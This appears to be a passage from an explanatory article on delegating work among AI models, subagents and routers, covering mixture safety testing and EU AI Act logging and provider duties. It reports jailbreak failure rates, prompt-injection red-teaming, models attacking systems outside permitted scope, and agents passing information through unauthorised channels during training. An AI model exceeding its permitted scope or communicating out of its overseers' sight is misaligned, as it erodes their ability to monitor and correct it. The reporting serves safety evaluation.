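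This matters for delegation because a large model's reasoning is the natural place to find out why it gave a subagent a particular job. Other developers may make that reasoning even harder to read. Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes data through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

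### The case for narrow parts

Some researchers think splitting up work can make AI systems easier to check. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose "expert orchestration", in which judge models rate many existing models and a router picks the best one for each request. They argue that a specialised model needs far fewer tests because it handles a narrower range of inputs, and that correcting it doesn't affect performance in other fields. Dividing a request into steps also lets operators monitor the work between steps, limits how much any one model controls, and allows operators to replace a model they don't trust.

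Most of these researchers work at Martian, a company that sells routing, and their position paper doesn't measure safety. Still, the mail sorter supports part of their case, because its output is much easier to check than a freely written reply.

Eric Drexler has long argued that advanced AI will consist of many separate services. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he writes that critical capabilities "can be isolated, monitored, and constrained" when systems have separate parts and defined interfaces. He also expects models from different groups to check each other's work.

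Drexler concedes that new combinations of parts can create new risks, and that a model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources if it specialised in coordination. He also expects models to stop exchanging text and pass each other internal numerical representations instead, which is a problem for his argument. A person who opened a subagent's report would then find only numbers, and the interfaces between parts would be much harder to monitor.

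In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) start from software engineering, where developers can test each module separately, sometimes prove it correct, and give it only the permissions it needs. A mail sorter, for example, needs neither internet access nor the power to issue refunds. Withholding both limits the harm if the sorter fails or an attacker takes control of it.

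The same paper says the comparison with ordinary software fails on verification, because some programming languages let a developer prove before release that code meets its specification, but nobody can specify exactly what makes a good email reply. This favours scripts over spin-off models wherever a script can do the job. Even a module with few permissions can be dangerous if the next part uses its output unchecked. For example, an attacker could use a model that answers emails automatically to spread a spam worm.

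### Testing the mixture

Developers mostly publish safety scores for individual models, even when customers use a mixture. The GPT-5 system card, for instance, gives separate scores for the fast model and the reasoning model that ChatGPT's router chose between. These are the shares of unsafe answers when testers used known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals:

| Subject of the prompts | Fast model | Reasoning model |
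|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% |

On prompts about non-violent crime, the mixture's rate could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 6.6%, depending on which model the router sent them to. Weighting the average by each model's share of ordinary traffic would be misleading, because routing isn't random and someone planning a crime may not write like an ordinary user. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate which model a router selects by how they word a request.

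OpenAI also tested the finished product. Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to attack ChatGPT with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. They reported 47 findings, including 10 notable issues. In a separate benchmark, the reasoning model by itself had resisted such attacks better than any other model tested. The model's good score therefore didn't guarantee that the product was free of problems, although the system card doesn't show whether tests of the model alone would have missed those 10 issues.

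The software around a model can also make it safer. OpenAI's August report describes preliminary experiments in which its models ran with the standing instructions and software of its coding product, Codex, instead of a basic research set-up. With this change, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the permitted scope could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. Testing only the bare model can therefore greatly overstate the risk of one product and understate the risk of another.

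Agents can also behave differently when other agents are around. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a collaboration tool, but it found that in rare cases during training, agents on separate tasks exchanged information in other ways, even with the tool switched off. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind increased sharply. Neither testing agents one at a time nor logging the collaboration tool would have revealed this.

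Parts can fail together without any such contact. Suppose the support desk's sorter is 97% accurate and its parcel script always returns the right date. When the sorter files a refund dispute under "delivery", the script sends the customer a correct delivery date that doesn't address the dispute. The script passes every test, and the sorter passes any test that allows a 3% error rate. Quirke and colleagues discuss objections about cost, speed and market concentration, but not failures of this kind.

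Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten parts with two versions each can form 1,024 systems. The desk can instead send a few hundred complete cases through the system it runs, have someone judge the final replies, and repeat the test whenever it replaces a part. This takes more work than testing the sorter alone, but it checks the replies customers receive.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

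The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep records of what their AI systems do. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. A system that answers questions at a parcel help desk would almost certainly not count as high-risk, but one that allocates shifts at an agency might, depending on what information about each worker it uses.

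A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and in operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

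Providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, requires otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the provider's control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). If a system sends part of its work to another company's model, some of the records may stay with that company.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines, as the law firm Cooley explains. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates:

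| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As Küsters points out, the Act also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, so it would not require such logs from a developer's internal experiments.

Article 12 doesn't mention routers or subagents, so people can disagree about how much of a delegated task a provider has to log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. This is one interpretation, which no court has confirmed, but the refund case supports the practical point. A log of the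 subagent's summary and the final reply would look complete, but an investigator would still need to know who was supposed to check the summary against the emails.

For spin-off models, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide recommends giving every dataset and training run its own identifier. An investigator could use these identifiers to trace a strange answer back to the logged emails the model learned from.

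### When a modified model gets a new provider

A company that trains a spin-off model changes somebody else's model, which raises the legal question of who is responsible for the result. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, says the AI Act leaves this open for general-purpose models. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines.

Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose a systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it has to document its changes and the new training data. According to the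 European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters once on the support desk's 20,000 emails, at 3,000 tokens each, would take about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/11,000 of the lower of the two fallback thresholds, so the desk would need over 200 million emails to reach it.

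The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. A few hundred examples turned a nearly useless small model into a good sorter for NVIDIA's staff assistant, and even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. A company can therefore change a model in ways that matter for safety while the original developer remains its legal provider. The computation threshold spares thousands of small companies paperwork, but it gives them no reason to repeat the safety tests.

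Separate rules apply to complete high-risk systems, regardless of the amount of computation. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it sells such a system under its own name, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The agency could therefore become a provider by using a general-purpose assistant to decide who gets which shifts, even if it never trained a model.

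It is less clear whether replacing a router or one of its models counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on the question, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A provider that expects to replace its models every few months would benefit from describing those changes in the original assessment and testing the whole system after each one.
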